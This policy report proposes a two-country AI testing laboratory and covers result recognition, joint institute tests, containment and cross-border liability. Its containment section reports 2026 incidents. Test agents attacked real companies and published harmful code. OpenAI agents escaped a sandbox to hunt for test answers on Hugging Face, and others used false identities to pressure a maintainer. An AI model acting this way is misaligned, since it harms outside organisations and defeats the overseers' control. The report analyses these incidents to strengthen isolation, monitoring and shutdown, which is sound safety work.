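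So far, governments have mostly avoided the problem of access by choosing models that anyone can get. When the US and the UK agreed in 2024 to test AI together, they planned their first joint exercise on "a publicly accessible model", according to IT Pro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards*. Public models are good for developing test methods, but governments often cannot download the models that worry them most.

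For those models, the national institute of country A or B could do the deep test and pass its findings to the laboratory, but the other country would then have to trust a summary. Or the developer could run the laboratory's tasks on its own premises while staff from both countries watch. That would give the two countries equal access, but the developer would see the tasks, so the laboratory would have to replace them afterwards. This seems worth doing for a few very important tests.

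### What a result is worth across the border

Suppose the laboratory gets its access and finds serious errors in 5% of the agent's letters. A hospital or regulator in B has to decide how far to rely on that figure. Four properties matter:

- **Repeatability** means that the same testers get about the same result when they run the same test again on the same system.
- **Comparability** means that two teams' scores measure the same thing closely enough for someone to compare them.
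- **Accreditation** means that an independent body has checked whether a tester has the staff, equipment and procedures for a particular kind of test.
- **Legal recognition** means that a country's authorities accept a foreign result for some purpose under their own law, such as permission to sell a product.

Repeatability, accreditation and legal recognition don't guarantee one another. A faulty program can give the same wrong score every time, and a treaty could oblige a country to accept results that nobody can repeat. Accreditation is well established for ordinary laboratories. ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard for their competence, and accreditation bodies in many countries accept each other's decisions. But an accreditor checks a laboratory against an agreed method, such as one for measuring lead in water, and few such methods exist for AI agents. Legal recognition usually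 needs an agreement between governments. Under the EU's AI Act, a testing body in a non-EU country can certify certain high-risk systems only if that country has an agreement with the EU.

### Where the institutes disagreed

The best evidence on comparability comes from three rounds of joint tests published by an international network of AI security institutes. The network's members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US (AI Security Institute, 2026). *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes) covers a pilot from late 2024. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a second exercise, which the institutes ran in the months up to February 2025. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers a third, on agents,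 from July 2025.

| Exercise | Models under test | Languages | Tasks | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Llama 3.1 405B | English, and 14 languages in one test | School mathematics, reading, general knowledge | Scores differed between institutes |
| Multilingual | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B) | 10 | 699 prompts on crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass instructions | 85% and 74% of replies acceptable on average |
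| Agents: fraud and data leaks | One closed and one open-weight model | 9 | 156 tasks per language | Safe behaviour in about 46% and 23% of tasks |
| Agents: cyber security | Two open models | No comparison | 119 hacking exercises | Choice of exercises affected success most |

In the pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave the same model the same mathematics problems. It scored 96.4% in the US, 94.8% in the UK and 89.9% in Singapore. The teams compared their code and logs and traced the differences to how their programs extracted the answer from the model's text and to limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

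The US, Singapore and the UK got different scores for the same model on the reading test, although none of them had made a mistake. The US institute, which had spent more time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, got 82.7. Singapore and the UK used basic instructions and got 77.5 and 73.3. A regulator who saw only the British and American scores might think they came from two models, one clearly better than the other.

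The later exercises used another AI model to judge the replies, and people checked its work. Vij and colleagues report that the judge and the human reviewers disagreed on whether 59 of the 800 Japanese replies, or just 7%, were acceptable. In all 59 cases, the people had rejected the reply and the judge had passed it. The people rejected 111 replies in total, so the judge missed more than half of the harmful ones. A laboratory that reported only the 93% agreement would make its judge look much more reliable than it was.

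The judges did worse with agents. One disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. Disagreement was highest for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The rate of safe behaviour for one model in one language also comes from a single run of 156 tasks, so a rate near 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way from chance alone.

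Human reviewers disagreed with each other as well. In the second exercise, a prompt about disabling copyright protection got similar replies in English and French. The French reviewer judged the French reply detailed enough to act on, but the English reviewer did not judge the English reply to be. In the third, reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether an agent may send a doctor personal data that identifies the patient. Sending such data is a normal part of a hospital agent's work, so the laboratory would have to agree on a rule with clinicians before counting errors.

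The cyber security tests show how much a single run can mislead. The institutes gave each model ten attempts at every exercise. In one set of 79 exercises, one model succeeded in some attempts and failed in others on 45, and the other did so on 39. Changing the agent's instructions made no significant difference to the overall success rate, although instructions had apparently mattered a great deal in the pilot's reading test. Testers therefore cannot assume they know which settings matter, and have to vary them each time and report the range.

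Joint tests don't necessarily let every partner check the results. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's role and found that the institutes leading an exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the agents, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools. There is no record of Canada running a model in any of the exercises either, so the division isn't simply between rich and poor countries. Adan and colleagues could not tell whether Kenya and Canada had chosen these roles.

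Dividing the work this way is efficient and does little harm while the aim is to improve methods. It is a weakness if a country is later expected to accept the results, because a partner that has never run the test cannot easily tell a fault in the model from a fault in the other side's program. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant get direct access to the model and lead at least one part of the work. A joint laboratory could meet this condition with little extra effort by having staff from B repeat a sample of each test with their own code.

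### Steps towards recognition

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has begun to turn these lessons into common practice. Its guidance on automated tests, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), was published in July 2026 and covers how to set a test's objectives and choose suitable evaluations. The network's members also have national aims. NIST (2026) wrote in February that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network, as well as for good measurement science.

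The UK and Canada have gone furthest in naming recognition as a goal. On 13 October 2026 they renewed a 2024 partnership between their institutes. They plan to develop compatible standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices", according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). They will also exchange information on new abilities and risks, sharing the more sensitive reports through the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The text refers to recognising security practices, but it does not commit regulators in either country to accept the other's tests, and it sets no deadline.

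### One test for two countries

The argument for accepting one test in both countries is mainly that it saves clinicians' time. In the hospital case, clinicians need 500 hours to review 3,000 letters, and repeating the test in B would take another 500. B would learn almost nothing new from the repeat if A and B want to know the same thing, the first test was run under conditions that resemble both countries, the testers were competent, and hospitals will use the version that was tested, but each of these assumptions can be wrong.

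A and B may want to test for different things because their laws differ. Canadian testers found an example in the second exercise. One prompt was meant to check whether a model would help someone infringe the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The copyright had expired in Canada at the start of 2016, so a helpful answer was harmless there, but in the UK it lasts until the end of 2035. A similar problem would arise if A let an agent book appointments without asking the patient and B did not.

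This objection applies more to sharing verdicts than to sharing measurements. The laboratory can report how often the agent booked without asking, and each country can decide whether that is acceptable. Chemical safety testing already works this way. Since 1981, OECD countries have had to accept each other's test data on chemicals if the laboratory followed agreed methods and quality rules, but each country still decides whether to allow the chemical. AI testing would first need equally settled methods.

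Differences in language and population are a more serious problem, because they change the measurements. In the second exercise, attacks that tried to make one of the two models ignore its instructions succeeded 64% of the time in Japanese and 26% in English. For the other model, the figures were 33% and 23%. A Japanese hospital would have learned very little about that risk from a British test of the first model. Patients also differ in their illnesses and medicines, and hospitals differ in how they write records.

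B could address this by accepting the main test and adding its own smaller one. Reviewing 600 local letters would take clinicians in B 100 hours, compared with 500 hours for 3,000 letters. With an error rate near 5%, the margin of error would be about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for the larger sample. That is precise enough to show whether the agent makes errors twice as often in B, but not to judge its performance on a rare disease. If A and B use different languages, the local test should probably be as large as the original.

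If one partner country doubts the testers' competence, those doubts are easier to resolve in a joint laboratory than elsewhere, because that country's own staff can watch the test and read the logs. Accreditation would help a third country that has no staff in the laboratory.

The last condition, that hospitals use the version the laboratory tested, is the hardest to guarantee. A developer can change a model on its servers without changing its name. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change significantly even during the 20 business days before its release. The developer can also alter the agent's instructions or tools, and either change could make an accurate report out of date.

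If the laboratory holds the weights, it can calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, which a hospital can compare with that of its own copy. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the laboratory can only look for changes in behaviour. It could repeat a test on the same 200 letters every month. At a serious error rate of 5%, it would expect ten errors, and it could investigate whenever there were 16 or more. An unchanged agent would reach that threshold in less than one month in 20, while an agent whose error rate had doubled would reach it in about six months out of seven. The test would often miss a smaller deterioration, so it cannot replace a duty to report changes.

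The most realistic agreement would require regulators in B to accept the laboratory's measurements as evidence about a named version for perhaps a year, with a local test added where language or patients differ. Acceptance should lapse if the developer or the firm makes a significant change without reporting it. A firm that updates its agent every week would find this burdensome, but it could agree with the laboratory in advance which changes are minor and which require a new test.

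## Keeping a test contained: what failed in 2026 and whose duty it was

A laboratory with access to a model, perhaps with reduced safeguards, must make sure that its tests harm nobody outside. If someone connected the hospital agent's practice mailbox to the internet by mistake, real patients could receive letters about invented illnesses. The duty to prevent such harm is separate from the duty to pay for it afterwards, because an insurer with no role in the test can pay, but only someone able to act before or during the test can prevent the harm.

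Prevention has five parts:

1. Designing the test, so that the agent has a permitted way to succeed and clear limits on what it may touch.
2. Isolating the test environment from everything outside those limits.
3. Watching the run while it happens.
4. Stopping it when something goes wrong.
5. Warning outsiders whom the agent has reached or may reach.

Between April and July 2026, some of the best-equipped organisations in the field failed at one or more of the first four.

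### One faulty environment, four developers

Irregular, a security firm in Tel Aviv, tests how well AI models can hack. It uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into simulated machines and find a hidden piece of text. In 2026 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all broke into real organisations' systems during its tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI disclosed a break-in by its own agents, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its models had breached three organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet.

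In four of the six runs, an invented company shared its name with a real web domain. The model had trouble reaching the simulated target, attacked the real company instead, and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In the fifth, a model uploaded harmful code to a public software library, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In the sixth, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the company was real and stopped.

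Anthropic had supplied the models and instructions, and Irregular had supplied the environment. Neither company noticed the open connection until Anthropic's review in late July. The first two affected organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" between the two companies and listed checks that both had missed. It also wrote that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

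Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of names to an oversight by the company's engineers, who chose the name and missed the real domain in their background check. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, later said staff had not set up the isolation as intended and also blamed time pressure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a series of tests.

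Irregular traces all its customers' disclosures to one scenario, but Anthropic describes three. The Record reported criticism that Irregular's account covers only the case with the shared name. A better name would not have prevented the upload or the scan, so the open connection seems to have been the more important fault.

A Meta spokesperson said that a misconfiguration by the company's tester, Irregular, had given Meta's Muse Spark model internet access, as quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July. OpenAI (2026) also attributed its case to a misconfigured environment, and said it would review its own approach to outside testing.

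In May, Google's Gemini model guessed a password at one company and used login details it had found in public records to enter the systems of two others. Google learned of this at the end of July, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026), but confirmed it publicly only on 18 September, after a Wall Street Journal report. Google thought it did not need to announce this because Gemini had stopped by itself and the safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It did make sure the three companies knew.

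Google's reasoning is weak as an account of containment because the isolation had already failed when Gemini stopped, after entering three companies' systems. Irregular also delayed public knowledge of the problem by saying little about it. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined in early August to say whether other clients were affected. Google had already heard about its own case by then.

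Irregular explains that the incidents were hard to spot because they occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps, and because ordinary monitoring tools also flag the attacks a model is supposed to make. By Anthropic's count, six of 141,006 runs were bad, so someone who read 1,000 transcripts at random would have had a 4% chance of finding at least one. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000.

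But testers can monitor network traffic as well as read transcripts. If an environment should have no internet access, any connection to an outside address is a fault, whatever the agent is trying to do. A simple network alarm should therefore have caught all six runs at their first outside connection.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped from a sealed environment through previously unknown flaws in a shared software service. They then broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models and datasets, to look for answers to the test. OpenAI had built the environment, supplied the models and run the test, so no contractor shared the blame.

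OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges several missed warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Staff traced it to the hacking test, but those on call said there was no need to stop the run, according to the company's technical report.

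In early July the agents' activity disabled the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, but the leaders of the response had not understood why the message board mattered. The main break-in took place from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and the company linked the two events the next day and told Hugging Face.

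OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not used them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably somewhat generous, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident, knowing what had happened.

The design of the test also contributed. It included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent is more likely to try a forbidden method when it has no permitted way to succeed and gets no credit for giving up.

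OpenAI also took longer to shut down the models than to stop the test. It ended the active runs soon after investigating the alarm, and by 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models involved. But on 29 July they found and shut down another version. A laboratory therefore needs a list of what is running and where, as well as the authority to stop it.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent AI research organisations, reviewed the agents' behaviour. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI asked them to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. The public evidence about the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mostly from OpenAI.

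### British tests with internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

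Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, spread over nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). These figures are not a reliable comparison of the models, because one agent took a large share of the actions and later agents used accounts and files that earlier ones had left behind.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. The institute had general security monitoring but none designed for the test itself. It mostly blamed its own choices. It had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and it had not told the agents how they could use that access. In some runs, faulty instructions also led the agent to believe that it could succeed only by going beyond the task.

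The programmer Simon Willison found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" because the network was open and the filters were missing. That is a fair criticism of the design, but AISI responded quickly compared with the organisations in the other cases. Still, AISI knew its environment was open and had to rely on a volunteer to refuse the code.

| Test | Who built the environment | Who supplied the model | Who watched | Who noticed | Main explanation |
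|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests at Irregular | Irregular | Anthropic | Both, but not closely enough | Anthropic, in a later review | Anthropic: a misunderstanding; Irregular: human error |
| Meta's test at Irregular | Irregular | Meta | No public details | No public details | Meta: Irregular's misconfiguration |
| Google's test at Irregular | Irregular | Google | No public details | Google learned of it in late July | Both: unintended internet access |
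| OpenAI's test at Irregular | Irregular | OpenAI | No public details | Irregular, which told OpenAI | OpenAI: a misconfigured environment |
| OpenAI's own test | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, without its reasoning monitors | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | OpenAI: its safeguards and the models' behaviour |
| AISI's 122 runs | AISI | Anthropic and OpenAI, among others | AISI, with general security monitoring | AISI | AISI: its test design and the agents' persistence |

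### What changed afterwards

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026), published on 1 October, reports that the institute has tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests. It could then resume most of its testing. It had also promised to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

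OpenAI is restricting internet access and moving risky work into more isolated environments. It now requires staff to monitor models' reasoning in every test that gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also defining who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

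Irregular intends to check invented names before every run, since someone can register a matching domain at any time. It also intends to agree the details of each set-up with its customers in writing. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day its review found the first suspicious transcripts, and promised stricter checks on its contractors. It later paused some training and reorganised, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026).

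On 16 October three US agencies, including NIST, published ten voluntary practices for training and testing highly capable agents. They cover "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that break the operator's explicit or implicit limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should allow connections only to approved addresses and have a policy for shutting agents down, including when a monitor fails. A run should start or resume only if senior leaders accept the risk.

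The word "implicit" matters for cases like AISI's. Its agents were allowed to use the internet and were not explicitly banned from deceiving strangers, but AISI obviously did not want them to deceive anyone. A joint laboratory should still write down its limits, because staff from two countries may disagree about which ones are obvious.

### The argument for making the operator responsible

Most of these changes concern networks, monitors and shutdown tools. In a joint laboratory, only the operator can close a connection for every user, see all the traffic and switch off the machines. The firm from B cannot inspect a firewall in A from its office, and the developer in C may not know which other systems share the network.

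Making the operator responsible also protects more firms at once. A single fault at Irregular affected models from four developers. A fault in a joint laboratory could affect every firm that uses it, and a repair by the operator would help them all. If the contract makes one organisation responsible for checking the connection, two companies are also less likely to make different assumptions about it.

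The Hugging Face case shows that giving an operator clear responsibility and all the necessary powers is not enough by itself. OpenAI, the operator, had both and still let the test continue after an alarm. But clear responsibility made it easier to see which decisions had gone wrong. In Irregular's case, outsiders still know little about who should have checked what.

### What the developer and the user know

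One objection is that the developer knows best what the model can do. It trained the model, has seen how earlier versions behaved, and can compare results from several testers. An operator that underestimates a model will probably build an environment too weak to contain it. Even AISI, whose staff specialise in such tests, found more severe behaviour than it expected.

But developers can be surprised too. OpenAI knew more about its models than any outside laboratory could, and its test environment still failed. Anthropic told its models they had no internet access because it was wrong about Irregular's network. A developer can know a model well without knowing whether a test network in another country is connected to the internet.

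The developer's knowledge of the model is therefore a good reason to make it warn the operator, but not to make it responsible for the test facility. Before the test, the developer should disclose any known tendency of the model to break limits and any serious incident involving the same or a closely related version. It has a larger duty if the model runs on the developer's servers, because it can then see every request and cut off the model. An operator that has received the weights must handle the monitoring and any shutdown itself.

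The second objection is that the user chooses the task. The firm from B decides whether its agent has to book an appointment when none is available, and whether reporting the problem counts as success. A badly designed task can push an agent towards a forbidden solution, as it may have done in the OpenAI and AISI tests. The user also knows what the product needs, while the operator might not realise that a harmless-looking calendar program sends real text messages.

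NIST found that its automated review of test transcripts spotted shortcuts more reliably when it had a description of the task and its intended solution. This supports a duty on the user to describe the task honestly and supply that solution. But the user should not decide whether the environment is safe, because it has an interest in a fast, cheap test and cannot see what other users' agents are doing.

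### Duties that follow control

Both objections are right that the operator cannot do everything, but neither justifies taking the network away from it. Each party should be responsible for what it controls and for telling the others what only it knows. When the work is divided, each party may assume that another has done it. The contract should therefore assign each task to one party and make the operator responsible for any task not listed.

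The operator also has to be able to refuse a test. If it has three days to build an environment and would lose the customer by asking for a fourth, it does not fully control the network in practice. The two governments can help by not tying the laboratory's funding to the number of tests it finishes.

One named person on each shift should be able to stop any run immediately, without asking the user, the developer, the director or either government. That person needs to know what the agent is allowed to do, or an alarm during a hacking test will look like part of the exercise. We think this knowledge matters as much as the formal power to stop a run, since OpenAI's on-call staff in June had traced the activity correctly and still misjudged it.

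A low threshold for stopping would cost little in an ordinary test. The hospital agent uses eight graphics processors (GPUs), so a mistaken 24-hour stop would waste 192 GPU-hours, or €384 at €2 per GPU-hour. The firm might also have to rebook its clinicians, which would cost more, but even several false alarms would do less harm than one letter giving a real patient the wrong dose. A stop should freeze the machines and keep the logs to preserve the evidence.

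People are too slow to be the only protection. The harmful code from Anthropic's test ran on 15 systems in about an hour. If it had reached them at a steady rate, a team that took 30 minutes to decide would have protected only about half of them. The system should therefore cut the connection automatically and sound an alarm when an agent crosses the boundary, and the run should stay stopped until the person on duty decides what happens next.

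Restarting a test needs a higher threshold, because the people asking to restart it will usually be the ones who want the result. We would require a written explanation of the cause, a successful test of the repair, and approval from the laboratory's safety board.

The following division is our own proposal, and no laboratory has adopted it.

| Part of the duty | Operator | User | Developer | Both governments |
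|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Check that the task has a permitted solution; write down the limits | Describe the task, its intended solution and every outside service the product uses | Disclose known risks and past incidents with the model | Decide in advance which kinds of test need special approval |
| Isolation | Block outside connections by default; check them before each series of runs | Replace live accounts with invented ones | Secure the connection if the model runs on its servers | Fund independent inspections, open to staff from both countries |
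| Watching | Monitor network and agent live; record the exact configuration of each run | Keep someone available who can explain the agent's behaviour | Watch requests on its own servers and alert the operator | Make sure both countries can inspect the logs |
| Stopping | Name one person per shift who can stop any run | Ask for a stop when in doubt; never restart alone | Cut off the model if it sees danger | Accept that a stop needs no political approval |
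| Warning | Tell affected outsiders, the user and the developer at once | Tell customers who use the same product | Tell other testers of the same model | Help to reach organisations abroad |

The record of each configuration matters because an operator may discover a fault months after a test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that customers should then be able to find out whether their tests were affected. A joint laboratory should give both countries this right, including for tests run by the other country's firms.

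### The hospital test under these rules

Before the firm from B starts its test, it gives the operator a list of everything its agent connects to, including the calendar, the email program and the model on the developer's servers in C. The firm also explains that if the calendar is full, the agent should leave a note for a nurse and stop, so that it has a permitted way to finish every task.

The developer discloses that an earlier version sometimes looked for other contact details when an email bounced. The operator therefore puts the mailbox on a domain that internet standards reserve for testing, so nobody can own a matching address. The operator allows only one outside connection, to the developer's servers, and uses it only after the laboratory has a lawful way to send patient data there. A staff member from B then tries to reach other addresses from inside the environment and fails.

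Suppose that at 2 a.m. the agent cannot book a follow-up and tries to contact a real clinic. The network blocks the request and freezes the run. The person on duty, who happens to be from A, checks the written limits and calls the firm's engineer. The engineer thinks it is a harmless bug and wants to continue, because clinicians are due to review the letters at 9 a.m.

The run stays stopped. In the morning the operator finds that the firm had updated its calendar program overnight, and the new version included the clinic's real booking address. No message got out, so the clinic doesn't need an urgent warning, but the operator tells the developer and checks whether other users have the same program. The firm removes the address, staff from both countries repeat the connection test, and the safety board approves a restart. If the message had reached the clinic, the operator would have had to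 phone the clinic that night, before anyone had worked out who was at fault.

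## Liability and incident reporting across two legal systems

Suppose the hospital agent's message did reach a clinic in country F, which has no part in the laboratory. The agent cancelled hundreds of appointments and crashed the booking system for a week. Several patients missed treatment and became seriously ill, and the clinic lost income and records. Four kinds of claim could follow, each with its own rules.

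| Claim | Who claims from whom | Can a contract between the laboratory's parties limit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | The patients and the clinic, from anyone responsible for the harm | No |
| Penalty | A regulator or prosecutor, from whoever broke a rule; the money goes to the state | No |
| Contract claim | The user, operator and developer, from each other | Yes, within limits |
| State responsibility | Country F, from A or B, under international law | No |

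A firm that avoids one of these claims can still be held liable under another. Even if a regulator agrees not to fine the firm from B, the patients can still sue it, and a liability cap in its contract with the operator doesn't reduce the damages they can claim.

### The AI Act's exemption for research

If A is in the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is the first law to check. It exempts research, testing and development work on an AI system before anyone places it on the EU market or puts it into service there. The firm from B could therefore run its agent on old records in the laboratory without meeting the Act's requirements for a finished product. Other EU law, such as the GDPR, still applies.

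The exemption does not cover a version that the firm already sells in the EU, but it still applies if the firm sells that version only in B. The developer in C keeps its duties for a model it has already released. Most importantly, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, which means a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. Sending the agent's letters to patients would be such a test. Letting doctors on a ward read the drafts beside their own letters probably would be too, since a ward is not a laboratory.

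An accidental escape fits neither category well. The firm planned a closed test and never meant to collect data from the clinic in F, so it was not testing in the real world in the usual sense, but its agent did act there. The Act doesn't seem to have an express rule for this, so an escape from a laboratory may fall outside all of its duties, even if it does more harm than an approved test on a ward.

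### Real-world tests and sandboxes since the 2026 omnibus

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the EU's AI Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that only drafts letters and books appointments may not be high-risk. If it also recommends doses, it is probably a medical device that needs outside certification, which would make it high-risk.

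Before the omnibus, the Act's scheme for real-world tests outside a sandbox did not cover AI in medical devices. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended it to them, and the change has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing* (2026). The separate EU rules on clinical studies of devices still apply. For a test on a ward in A, the main conditions are:

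- The firm submits a plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority does not answer within 30 days, this generally counts as approval.
- A firm from outside the EU appoints a legal representative inside it.
- The test lasts no more than six months, with one possible extension of six months.
- Patients give informed consent and can withdraw at any time.
- Staff can reverse or ignore whatever the agent decides.

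The firm remains liable for any damage it causes during such a test.

A regulatory sandbox offers more protection from fines. Under Article 57, authorities may not fine participants for breaking the AI Act if they keep to the agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith (*Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*, ai-act-law.eu). This protection can extend to other laws, such as the GDPR, but only if the authority responsible for that law actively took part in supervision and gave guidance. Participants "remain liable" to third parties for damage from the experiment. A sandbox in A cannot stop a regulator in B or F from imposing a fine.

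The protection may be worth less to a small firm than it appears. Most breaches of the Act carry a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies or lower for small ones. A hospital firm with a turnover of €4 million would therefore risk a fine of at most €120,000, while patients' claims could be far larger. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) cites a World Bank warning that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh the benefits of a sandbox.

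The omnibus gave each EU country until 2 August 2027, a year longer than before, to have a sandbox running. The text provides for joint sandboxes only between EU members, so a partner outside the EU would have to make separate arrangements for its own regulator. The omnibus also lets the European Commission's AI Office open its own sandbox, mainly for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model. This sandbox excludes AI in medical devices. The hospital agent would not qualify, because its model comes from another company.

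### Whether a prototype is a product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers pay for damage caused by a defective product even if nobody proves they were careless. It counts software, including AI, as a product, but excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. Only individuals can claim, so a clinic's patients could use the directive but the clinic could not. They can claim for death, injury, damage to property, unless they use it only for work, and loss of data that they never use for work.

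The directive makes some claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and no company can use a contract to reduce what it owes the victim.

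A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing on the market means first supplying the product for distribution or use in the course of business, even free of charge. Putting into service means first using, in the course of business, a product that has not yet been placed on the market. An agent that is kept in a closed laboratory and writes letters about invented patients therefore seems to be outside the directive. But a patient who receives one of its letters on a ward could argue that the firm and the hospital had put the prototype into service.

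A case under the older directive supports that argument. In *Veedfald* (2001), a Danish hospital group made its own fluid for preserving organs, and the fluid ruined a donated kidney before the transplant. The EU's Court of Justice held that the group had put the fluid into circulation by using it to treat a patient, even though the group never sold the fluid. The judgment is probably a good guide for prototypes used on a hospital ward. It helps less with an agent that escapes from a closed test, because nobody was using the agent to treat the patients in F.

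Those patients would then have to show that someone was at fault under ordinary national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make this easier for people harmed by AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

Possible partners outside the EU have older or narrower rules. The UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 imposes similar liability for goods, but probably doesn't cover software sold separately from a device. Japan's 1994 product liability law is limited to movable objects, so it covers a medical device with faulty software but not the software alone. Singapore has no general strict liability, so a patient there would usually sue for negligence or breach of contract. A firm could face strict liability for its agent in Paris but not in London, even though the laboratory tested the same file for both.

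### Which court and which law

The patients in F first need a court that will hear their claim. If the operator is based in A, they can sue it there under EU rules. A's courts can usually hear a claim against the firm from B too, because the harmful act took place in A, but they would apply national rules because the firm is from outside the EU. The patients could instead sue the firm in B, or try the courts of F, where the harm occurred.

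A judgment from F may be hard to enforce. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019, which has applied between the EU and the UK since July 2025, generally covers judgments on injury claims only if the defendant was based in the country whose court gave the judgment or the harmful act took place there. Even if F had joined the convention, its judgment might not meet either condition. A patient may therefore have a better chance of being paid by suing in A or B.

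Under the EU's Rome II regulation, courts generally apply the law of the country where the damage occurs, even if they sit elsewhere. The UK kept this rule after leaving the EU. A court in Paris would therefore normally apply F's law to the patients' injuries. It would not apply the new Product Liability Directive, which matters only when the law of an EU country applies. Rome II's special rules for products on sale in the victim's country would not apply either, because nobody has sold the prototype anywhere. The court can instead apply the law of another country if the case has a much closer connection to it.

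Japan also starts with the law of the place where the harm occurs, but applies the law of the place of the act if nobody could normally have foreseen harm there. Singapore's courts traditionally require a claim to succeed under both Singapore law and the law of the place of the wrong, with some exceptions. If the laboratory were in Singapore, a patient might therefore lose because of a rule that doesn't exist in their own country.

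The choice of law and court in the contract between the firm and the operator does not bind the patients, who never signed it. A laboratory that may harm people in any country can't know in advance which country's law will govern their claims, so its insurance should cover claims worldwide.

### Governments and international organisations as defendants

Suing a public operator can be harder. A state is generally immune in other countries' courts for acts of government but not for commercial ones. Renting a machine to a hospital firm looks commercial, while a secret test for an intelligence service looks like an act of government. In A's courts, B could claim this immunity under international law but A could not, although A's national law may protect it. Even if B lost the case, it could usually stop creditors from seizing property it uses for public purposes.

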